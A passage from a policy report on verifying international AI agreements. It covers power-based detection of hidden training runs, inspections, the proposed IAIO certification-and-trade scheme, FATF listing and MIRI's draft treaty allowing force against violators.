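They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. When trained on the other disguises but not the one being tested, the classifier still detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It missed the fourth much more often until they added a special rule for it, which raised detection to 98 per cent or more. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the models for which the paper gives figures.

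The figures look good, but the evidence for relying on them in a treaty is weaker. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, while developers train a leading model on many thousands. Their examples of inference covered only the step in which a model processes a prompt, not the step in which it generates an answer, which is much of a real chatbot's work. The method also requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. But it has an advantage over chips' own power readings, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used to similar effect in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The operator could forge those readings because they pass through software it controls.

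*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) measures the power use of a whole building instead of individual chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or warms up, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking signals that drift. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring still caught 87 per cent of disguised runs, with false alarms at about one site in a thousand. In a small experiment, the disguise also required 93 per cent more compute to reach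 the same result.

These detection rates come entirely from simulated data, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The researchers had to design the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The meter also works by detecting a rhythm, which work other than training can produce. For example, a law-abiding operator might set off the alarm by running a large batch of test questions through a model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since supplied one, but it holds for a real site only if that site behaves like their simulation.

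Baker and colleagues also think the distinction between training and inference is too coarse for most rules. Developers increasingly use one model's output to train another, so some of the work behind a new model looks like inference. A power meter seems most useful for detecting training where an operator has declared none. The same few people did much of this research. Baker and Kulp, who worked together on the 2025 overview, each co-wrote one of the two power studies. Nobody has yet published a trial in a working data centre.

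### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. An inspectorate could interview developers' staff and protect or pay those who report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read part of their employer's declaration on a screen that neither the inspectors nor the employer's representative can see, and then asking them whether it is true. To discourage false accusations, the inspectorate could pay rewards only when other evidence confirms the report.

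Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could set them up sooner than anything else on the list. It is unclear how well they would work, because a government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal and closely watched people. Keeping the group small gets easier as AI takes over more of the engineering, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the site.

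Intelligence agencies can look for sites that a state has not declared, without its permission. In Iran and Syria, the first accusations came from outside the IAEA. This pattern is common enough that Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states. An international agency with its own spies would expose every member to a new risk. Smaller countries could rely to some extent on the United States and China to watch each other. But governments cannot easily check another country's secret evidence, as the Syrian case showed, so inspectors would still need to visit the suspected site.

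### Which IAEA tools carry over

The IAEA checks each kind of evidence against the others. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 agency tools has an equivalent for AI, and judges them by technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and the time they would take.

The agency's database of public information is the easiest of the three to copy. It automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check. Researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or company. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating, since AI developers already publish some information about their models but choose what to include. She rates a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre low, because no existing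 body could demand it. States would remove that political obstacle by creating an inspectorate. The inventory may therefore be the most useful of the three for comparing treaty designs, even though it is the least feasible now.

Many of the agency's other tools measure nuclear material and would not work for AI. Uranium leaves traces, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month is physically no different from one that did not. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend much more on records made at the time, and a state that kept inspectors out for a few months could create a gap in those records that later visits could not fill.

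### Inspection without giving away secrets

Access that would prove a state's compliance might also let a rival steal its models or learn how its military and intelligence services use AI. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. They note that even a power meter can be a risk, because someone who reads a chip's power draw a thousand times a second may be able to use it to smuggle data out. Combined readings don't pose the same danger. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes ten million readings a second, and the lowest rate they tested was about 38,000. The building-level meter of Kimpson and colleagues needs only two readings a second. States should find this slower meter much easier to accept, although it has so far worked only in simulation.

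One remedy is equipment that both sides trust. The parties would agree on a simple, public design for a tap or sensor, supervise its manufacture, and take random samples apart. This is practical for simple devices, which older factories can make, but not for AI chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

Another remedy is confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips. Several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all approved, the chip runs it, and they learn the result but not one another's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Harack and colleagues would combine either confidential computing or network taps with a data centre that the parties build and guard together on neutral ground. The operator would bring the data behind the hashes, the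 inspectors would bring their secret tests, and only the result would leave the building. However, confidential computing has the same security weaknesses as other chip features, and no civilian data centre today is thought to be safe from a capable state's hackers.

A fixed program could run the tests and leak very little information, but it could not follow up an odd result. A human inspector could follow up, but would remember what he or she saw. Baker and colleagues propose AI inspectors, which could investigate flexibly, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then have their memory wiped. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this. Each side would also need to know that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

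A one-word verdict would protect secrets very well but be hard for governments to use. The governments that abstained over Syria had ten earlier reports to read and still thought the evidence fell short. If a sealed machine reported only "not compliant", they could assess the machine but not the evidence behind its verdict. Baker and colleagues would allow the tests to report more when a case is doubtful, although even a few kilobytes might reveal a valuable algorithm. Governments will want to see more evidence when they are considering a more serious response, but the accused state will be less willing to show it.

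### How much one finding proves

Suppose an agreement covers 100 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit them all. An inspection catches a violator 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a compliant site 5 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they don't understate the accuracy of the methods above. A flagged site would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being the violator, because inspectors would wrongly flag about five of the 99 compliant sites on average.

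Suppose one of 100 sites is violating the agreement, and inspectors flag a violator 90 per cent of the time and an innocent site 5 per cent of the time. A flagged site then has about a 15 per cent chance of being a violator, though many people would say 90 per cent or more. On average, the inspectors flag 0.9 violators and 4.95 of the 99 innocent sites, and 0.9 divided by the total of 5.85 is 0.15. The innocent sites are so numerous that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are violators.

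A state that bombed a site because of one such finding would hit an innocent one about five times in six. Cutting off its supply of chips would be just as likely to be a mistake, though one that the state could reverse. A second inspection helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first:

| Inspections in a row that flag the site | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the violator |
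|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 4.95 | 15% |
| Two | 0.81 | 0.25 | 77% |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.01 | 98% |

Requiring three positive results makes a finding more certain, but it misses the violator 27 per cent of the time. The gain in certainty also depends on the errors being independent, and they often won't be. If inspectors relying on a power meter mistake a batch of test questions for training, they may well make the same mistake the next day. They would learn more by interviewing the staff or rerunning part of the computation than by reading the meter again.

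The weight of a positive result also depends on why the site was inspected. If a defector's evidence had already given one site a one-in-three chance of being the violator, a single positive inspection would raise the chance to 90 per cent. The same result from a routine visit would mean much less. Inspectors should therefore report the method's error rates and their reason for choosing the site with each finding, or governments will read too much or too little into it.

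A clean result is more informative, because a site that passes one inspection has only about a 1 in 940 chance of being the violator. But this estimate applies only to the 100 sites that the inspectors know about, so it doesn't rule out a violation at a hidden site.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors facing ambiguous evidence could first ask the operator to explain, then investigate the site more closely, and then use methods more intrusive than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, the inspectors could demand that the site switch off its chips until they have finished. In the example, this would idle about six data centres, roughly five of them innocent. That would be expensive but do no permanent damage, and it would stop any forbidden training on those chips. The states enforcing the agreement could also impose a partial penalty, so that nobody could escape punishment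 for a large violation by splitting it into several doubtful ones.

### What the verdict is for

Some ways of enforcing an agreement can make the inspectors' job easier. Harack and colleagues ask whether states should build some enforcement into the agreement, because that can change what they have to verify. One of their examples is a data centre whose equipment encrypts all outgoing data with keys from both sides. Neither side can read a copied file alone, so inspectors can worry less about copying.

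Baker and colleagues discuss a stronger version, in which chips cannot run a job without a licence. A hidden data centre would then soon be useless, so finding it would matter less. But whoever issued the licences could switch off a country's AI. If the inspectorate issued them, it could coerce states, and verification would no longer be separate from enforcement. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state issue its own licences from a small number of known machines, with inspectors able to see every licence but not refuse one.

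Who and what a finding must identify also depends on the planned response. To stop exports to Arland, other governments need to know that the state is responsible. To fine a company, they need to know whether the data centre's owner or a customer ran the job. To destroy the chips, they need to know which building holds them. The logs and meters in Arland could show that a run took place without showing who ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that agreements require companies and governments to report violations on their own chips or territory, so that a failure to report would count against them.

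Governments also have to believe the body that makes a finding. Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who co-wrote the 2025 overview and the Oxford report, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such a body needs access and credibility. He takes access to mean knowing where the largest data centres are, inspecting them, and testing the AI systems there against agreed standards. Credibility requires expertise, a highly international staff, and rigorous procedures that keep the body to establishing facts. The Lowy Institute adds that inspectors from a country with its own leading AI companies might go easy on those companies or spy on their rivals. For this reason it would like Australia to contribute, though it concedes that China would hardly see an American ally as neutral. Baker and colleagues point out that a body independent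 of the great powers also lacks their intelligence, unless they share it.

Brundage wrote during the bombing of Iran, which happened even though, in his view, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a decision inspectors could not see. He expects AI to have a similar "last mile" problem. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres, but they would struggle to track the top thousand, or to tell whether a company had quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to give diplomats time to react. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take hours or less, though he stresses that nobody knows yet.

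## Certifying countries and enforcing through trade

If every country had a regulator that inspected data centres, international inspectors could check the regulators instead. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would work this way. It would certify countries whose laws and regulators met international standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification, because the IAIO would judge whole jurisdictions rather than the companies in them.

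### From minimum standards to trade bans

The IAIO would begin by drawing up minimum standards with national regulators and AI companies. Trager and colleagues outline one possible set, with three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence to build or release a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ operations, and would have to tell the regulator in advance about the model's data, hardware and training methods. It would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third kind, and their operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse unlicensed customers.

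Governments would write the standards into national law, and their own regulators would issue the licences, check the companies and punish violations. A small country could ask the IAIO to do the checking, which would cost less than building an agency, but its own government would still impose the penalties.

The IAIO would then assess whether each country had adopted the rules and could enforce them, and would grant or refuse a certificate. On the six-step scale, it could certify compliance but go no further. Certified countries would enforce the rules by banning imports of goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, so companies there would lose foreign customers. They could also refuse to sell that country AI chips and other inputs.

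The main reason for certifying countries is to preserve secrecy. Only the national regulator would look inside a company, which avoids much of the conflict between access and secrecy that arises when international inspectors visit data centres. But a government could pass good laws and tell its regulator to ignore a favoured company. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO assess results as well as laws, and perhaps track who owns AI chips and where they are. Even so, the surest way to expose a dishonest regulator would be to inspect the companies, which the scheme is meant to avoid.

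Import bans are also hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country. Legal and illegal timber look the same too, so timber certifiers certify every firm that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues think similar tracing is possible for digital goods, though they concede software is harder to control than physical products.

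### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Punishing a violator usually creates a free-rider problem. Each state that stops trading with the violator bears a cost, while all states share the benefit, so each would prefer to leave the punishment to others. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes two versions of the scheme. In the basic version, countries choose whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate and its access to everyone else's market.

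Trager and colleagues say that the strong version reverses the usual collective-action problem. Restrictions would apply by default, and states that wanted to escape them would have to organise to change the international rules.

Suppose that Arland fails certification, and that Belmar and Cordia, two certified countries, both trade with it. Cordia earns $10 billion a year from AI trade with Arland and $30 billion from AI trade with Belmar. It would rather not enforce. Its yearly earnings would be:

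| Rule | Cordia cuts off Arland | Cordia keeps trading with Arland |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions are voluntary | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Restrictions are a condition of certification, and Belmar cuts off Cordia for ignoring them | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Restrictions are a condition of certification, but Belmar lets Cordia off | $30 billion | $40 billion |

If restrictions are voluntary, Cordia does better by continuing to trade with Arland, and may gain the business that Belmar has given up. Under the strong version, its choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to Belmar cutting it off. If Cordia defies the rule, it earns an average of 10 + 30(1 − *p*) billion dollars, which is less than the $30 billion it earns by complying only if *p* is above one third. If trade with Arland were worth more than $30 billion, Cordia would defy the rule even if it were certain to be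 cut off.

With only three countries, Belmar's threat is not very credible. Belmar would have to give up its own trade with Cordia, and no other certified country would be left to punish it for refusing. The two governments could also agree to drop the rule. If there were twenty other certified countries, Belmar would risk its access to all of them by sparing Cordia, and that many governments would find it much harder to agree on a change. The clause works best in a large group, but Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expect that the IAIO might begin with "just a few major players". The clause would then be weakest in its early years, unless those few had markets too large for any country to give up.

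Trager and colleagues acknowledge part of this danger. They say that the strong version would take more political will to launch, and that if a key state left, others could follow one after another, after which only the voluntary version might survive, if anything did. They suggest giving states some time before the requirement takes effect. As a precedent for the clause, they cite shipping, where they say similar requirements have worked well in some areas.

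### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards, and can bar that country's airlines if the regulator does not. The European Union and China have related policies. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country whose airlines want to fly to the biggest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

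ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved the safety problem. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to give similar help. This would be fairer, because a poor country may fail an audit without acting in bad faith.

Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that period, and ICAO did not begin regular compulsory audits until 1999. They attribute much of the improvement to national regulators, airlines and airports. The figures can't show how much the audits contributed, let alone the threat of losing access to foreign markets.

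The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is another UN agency that audits states but cannot punish them. Other governments use its findings and may detain a failing country's ships or refuse them entry to port. Ships that have called at that country's ports may also face inspections and delays elsewhere. The IMO describes the possible economic consequences as "serious and far reaching". Trager and colleagues give figures for the results of the aviation and money-laundering regimes but not for shipping.

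In both industries, officials can physically stop what the rules cover, because aircraft have to land and ships have to dock. But a foreign customer can use an AI model over the internet without anything passing through a port. An AI import ban would therefore have to work mainly through customers, by making it illegal for companies in certified countries to buy or build on a banned model.

### The money-laundering lists

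The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work, and FATF's member governments then decide whether to list the country. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan to fix their weaknesses. FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures against the worst cases on its "black list", which currently include Iran and North Korea. This puts FATF one step higher on the scale of powers than the IAIO would be.

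Grey-listing can be expensive even though it forbids nothing, because foreign banks may check a listed country's customers more closely or stop dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, between 2000 and 2017. They estimate that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joined the list, after allowing for other influences such as global interest rates. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, find a smaller drop of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, but they measured only the effect of the formal listing and excluded what banks and investors had already done in anticipation. When a country came off the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships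 they have ended.

Other results are mixed. According to Kida and Paetzold's review, Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, but Kudrle found little systematic effect on banking in 38 tax havens. The effect of listing is also hard to isolate, because FATF chooses countries with weak regulation, which might put off investors anyway. Banks also have other sources of information, including commercial services that profile individual customers and provide more detail than a list of countries can. Together, the studies make it likely that listing costs many countries money, but the amount is very uncertain.

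Governments do respond to the threat. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but add that it is hard to tell whether this has reduced money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui express the same reservation about their own results. Under an AI regime, many countries could likewise pass the required laws, with much less evidence that their regulators would stop a dangerous training run.

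### The complaint that listing is political

Pakistan is the usual example. ProPakistani reports that FATF grey-listed the country in February 2018 after a move by the United States, supported by Britain, France and Germany. It also cites a research paper estimating that Pakistan's listings between 2008 and 2019 may have cost the country $38 billion in output. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* criticizes listing for falling mainly on the Global South. At the time of its count, the list included twelve African countries and only three places in the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands.

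The regional count is weak evidence of bias. Poorer countries tend to have weaker regulators, so even a fair assessment would probably list more of them. Lawfare noted that an earlier grey list included two countries with close ties to Washington, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, a NATO member. This counts against some critics' view that FATF is under American control. Countries can also get off the list by doing what FATF asks. FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa after they completed their plans (FATF, 2025), and later removed Algeria and Namibia while adding Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (FATF, 2026).

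Pakistan's case is more troubling, because it suggests that a few powerful governments can influence which country is scrutinised, even if that country's failings are real. The danger would be greater with AI, since the governments on the IAIO's board might be voting on their main commercial and military rivals. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology, and would also include other states and independent experts. This might keep the leading countries in the scheme, but it would also give them a say in one another's certificates. The IAIO would hold considerable power, even without inspectors in data centres, if it could cut a country off from most of the world's AI trade.

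### Military projects and large states

The scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. It excludes whatever a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could therefore put a company's most dangerous project beyond the IAIO's reach by taking it under military control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur in national laws across its sample, and that governments often do not publish the rules for these areas. In those cases, an IAIO assessor reading a country's laws could not tell whether its military AI was under strict rules or none.

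Trager and colleagues give several reasons for leaving military AI out. Companies were doing most of the advanced work in 2023, governments already knew how to regulate civilian industries, and arms control is slow. In 2022, by their figures, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also expect civilian rules to influence armed forces, which buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, and to give regulators experience they could use in a later military agreement. These are good reasons to start with companies, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence would also have to cover military AI, because a government that wanted to build superintelligence could otherwise move the work into a military programme.

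Large countries might also withstand exclusion. The United States and China had by far the most private investment in AI in 2022, with Britain a distant third at about $4 billion. A country with a big home market can keep selling AI there, and one with its own chip industry can reduce the effect of export controls, although almost all the most advanced chips still come from Taiwan. The studies of grey-listing offer little guidance on such countries. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade.

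China has another reason to doubt the bargain. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to it on national security grounds. Under the IAIO scheme, a certificate would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, so China could meet every standard and still not get them. To make certification attractive, chip-making countries would have to promise to relax at least some of their existing controls.

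Excluding a leading AI power would also hurt the countries that did it. Companies around the world build on American models, so a government that banned products containing them would disrupt much of its own economy. Trager and colleagues are counting on most large markets to join, which would make membership more valuable than staying outside. If too few join, they would accept a smaller club of friendly states with its own stricter rules, though they concede that outsiders would see its standards as less legitimate.

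Excluded countries might also trade among themselves under another set of standards. China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 says that Beijing increasingly invokes "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions. Even if the new organisation never certifies countries, those that the IAIO rejected could turn to it instead.

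### Whether trade law would allow it

World trade rules generally forbid governments from discriminating between trading partners, but they allow exceptions. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the restrictions would probably be legal. Governments may limit trade when necessary to protect life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. They may also act to protect their essential security interests. The rules on technical standards favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

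A country that lost its market could still challenge the restrictions at the World Trade Organization. To judge whether a measure was necessary, a panel would consider four things:

1. how important the interest it protects is;
2. how much the measure contributes to protecting that interest;
3. how far it restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues are confident that preventing serious harm from AI is important. They accept that how much the measure would contribute, and what the alternatives to it are, would depend on the detailed design, but they think it would probably pass if it really reduced the danger.

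The question of alternatives looks the most difficult. Under the IAIO scheme, a certified country would ban even a demonstrably safe product if its maker had used AI from an uncertified country. The excluded country could argue that importers should test the product or certify the AI system, without restricting the rest of its trade. A possible answer is that testing a finished product can't reveal whether somebody is training a dangerous model elsewhere in the country. But the exceptions usually apply to the product itself, and Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to how it was made. They also note that lawyers debate whether existing trade law covers AI at all.

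### Proposals since 2023

No government has adopted the IAIO scheme. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would agree on a timetable and that states would settle the structure within six months of the summit. They cited the Chicago Convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of ICAO, FATF and other bodies, notes that formal treaties were more likely to win support at the end of the Second World War than they are now. It concludes that asking which functions AI needs is more useful than asking which institution to copy. The IAIO would partly avoid the difficulty of securing treaties because countries could restrict trade under their own laws, which Harack lists among its advantages.

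Some later proposals certify AI systems directly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited third parties check systems against common standards, so that a company could sell a certified product in several countries without repeating the tests. This would reward careful companies even where their government is negligent, and it would restrict trade less than a ban on a whole country. But companies would submit the systems they wanted to sell, so assessors might never see a secret or purely internal model. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) also argues for independent certification, but acknowledges that labels change behaviour only when buyers or governments give them force. In June, Connecticut passed a law setting up a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against the state's safety goals.

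Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also focuses on countries and cites the IAIO report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises the plan as a combination of national rules based on training compute, an international agency modelled on the IAEA, an agreement on secure chips modelled on the NPT, and a joint project among American allies to develop the most advanced AI. The same survey finds that this and other recent international plans depend on technology that is not yet ready, such as chips that meter their own computing. The IAIO would face this problem even if it left companies to national regulators. In the licensing system that Trager and colleagues describe, a regulator has to confirm that a company ran the project it declared on the hardware it declared, so it needs many of the same tools as an international inspector.

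## A draft treaty in which states may use force against violators

Losing trade might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it richer and stronger than all its former trading partners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, goes beyond trade restrictions. It would allow any member state to sabotage or bomb a project to build superintelligence, whether or not the host country had signed.

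MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies such severe terms on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which might have to last for decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt, and offer their fifteen articles as an example for negotiators to revise.

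### What the agreement would forbid

Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, a hundredth of the limit in the Arland example. Further training of models that existed when the agreement began would be limited to 10²³ operations. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to report it first, show inspectors the code and data, and wait for approval.

The main limit on training compute is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models had used more than 10²⁵ by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute every year. The agreement would also ban research into such methods,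 since they would otherwise soon make the limit largely ineffective.

Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that, nobody could move or sell AI chips without approval. Unlike the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, the agreement would also cover military and intelligence data centres. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to those sites and rely more on automated checks.

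Under a definition in Article II, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the other states are to assume that it is aiming for superintelligence. A government that wants to act against Arland therefore has to show only that the training run was too large, not what Arland hoped to build. Inspectors might be able to establish the size of the run.

### Who would check and who would decide

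A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, coordinate the monitoring of data centres, and collect reports from governments and whistleblowers. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee it. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto any decision of the technical body.

Besides verifying compliance, the technical body could order a pause if a run it was monitoring showed worrying capabilities. If it couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. In an urgent case, its director-general could change the training limits for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. The power to order a pause puts the technical body on the fifth of the six steps described earlier, because its decision obliges others to act.

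Article VII goes further by including, among its possible verification methods, chips that the Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. Disabling them would be coercion, the last of the six powers, and the Council could do it without finding that anyone had broken a rule. Both members, the United States and China, would have to agree, so they could switch off a third country's chips, but neither could use the Council to switch off the other's.

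Any member state could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, up to twenty inspections a year in any one country. If the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose voting rule makes an inspection hard to stop, but they reversed that rule. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block an inspection by withholding its consent, even if the suspected site was its own.

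### From a suspicion to a strike

Suppose Belmar and Arland have both joined the agreement, neither has a seat on the Council, and Belmar suspects Arland of training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Under Article XI, Belmar notifies Arland and the Council. Arland has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy Belmar, it can ask the Council to investigate and to order a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require Arland to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take what the draft calls Protective Actions.

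Under this procedure, the finding comes before the response, but Article XII lets Belmar skip it entirely. A state may take a Protective Action if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft does not define credible evidence, and Belmar does not have to convince anyone else before acting. Belmar should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies or when time is short, and Belmar decides whether those exceptions apply.

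Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and Belmar may not use them to take territory or overthrow Arland's government. Belmar must also publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. In return, the other members, including Arland, promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression or to retaliate. Arland would have to judge, perhaps within hours and before the Council ruled, whether the strike was proportionate enough for the promise to apply.

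Verification comes back in when the action has to end. Belmar must stop as soon as any one of the following happens:

- the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased;
- Arland verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips;
- Belmar itself concludes that the threat has passed.

Belmar can therefore end the action early on its own judgement, but it can't lawfully continue it once the coalition has certified that Arland has stopped. This is the firmest link between verification and force in the agreement, but the text does not specify which part of the coalition issues the certificate. If the Council does, both members have to agree, and if the technical body does, either member can veto it. The United States or China could therefore keep its own attack going by blocking the certificate, but Belmar could not.

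The Council also reviews every Protective Action. If it finds that Belmar acted without need or hit the wrong target, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. But this also requires consensus, and the draft doesn't require a member to stand aside when the Council is reviewing that member's own conduct. Either member could therefore block a finding that it had trained a forbidden model or bombed a legal one belonging to someone else.

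The technical body must give everything it learns to both the American and Chinese governments, so a veto would not keep inspection data from either. If the United States blocked a finding about an American site, China could still act on the data under Article XII. In practice, this article is the only way to use force under the agreement against either of the two leading AI powers, and it could hardly serve that purpose if a state had to wait for the Council. This creates a risk that one nuclear power might attack another based on its own reading of the evidence.

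### The independent agency in the earlier text

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same training limits, and its article on the use of force is nearly the same. It differs mainly in who inspects and who the inspectors answer to.

| | Earlier treaty text | Agreement of November 2025 |
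|---|---|---|
| Main verifier | An International Superintelligence Agency | The member states, above all the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate them |
| Executive Council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | A majority of the Council | Every member of the Council |
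| Inspectors | Agency officials whom accuser and accused both accept | Inspectors whom accuser and accused both accept |
| Approval of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The agency, with approval automatic after 30 days unless it refuses or asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
| Information about declared runs | Confidential, unless the agency finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
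| Budget | All members contribute | Council members contribute |
| Review of Protective Actions | The Council, which reports to a conference of all members | The Council |

The earlier agency would have resembled the IAEA. Its Council could have outvoted any government, including a permanent member of the Security Council. If the agency decided that a declared run broke the treaty, it would have had to give all members enough information to judge for themselves. The later agreement contains no such duty, although the Council must share "appropriate" information with a state that raises a concern.

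The technical body is much less independent in the later version. The Council's members fund it and can veto its decisions and dismiss its head. It cannot withhold information from the American and Chinese governments, each of which would run its own verification effort. American and Chinese staff would also interview researchers and serve as auditors inside high-risk organisations, jobs that the earlier text gave to the agency.

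Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on doing their own analysis, whatever an agency tells them. They also note that an international body with intelligence capabilities that could reassure everyone would be unprecedented. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked without one because each side verified the other's compliance.

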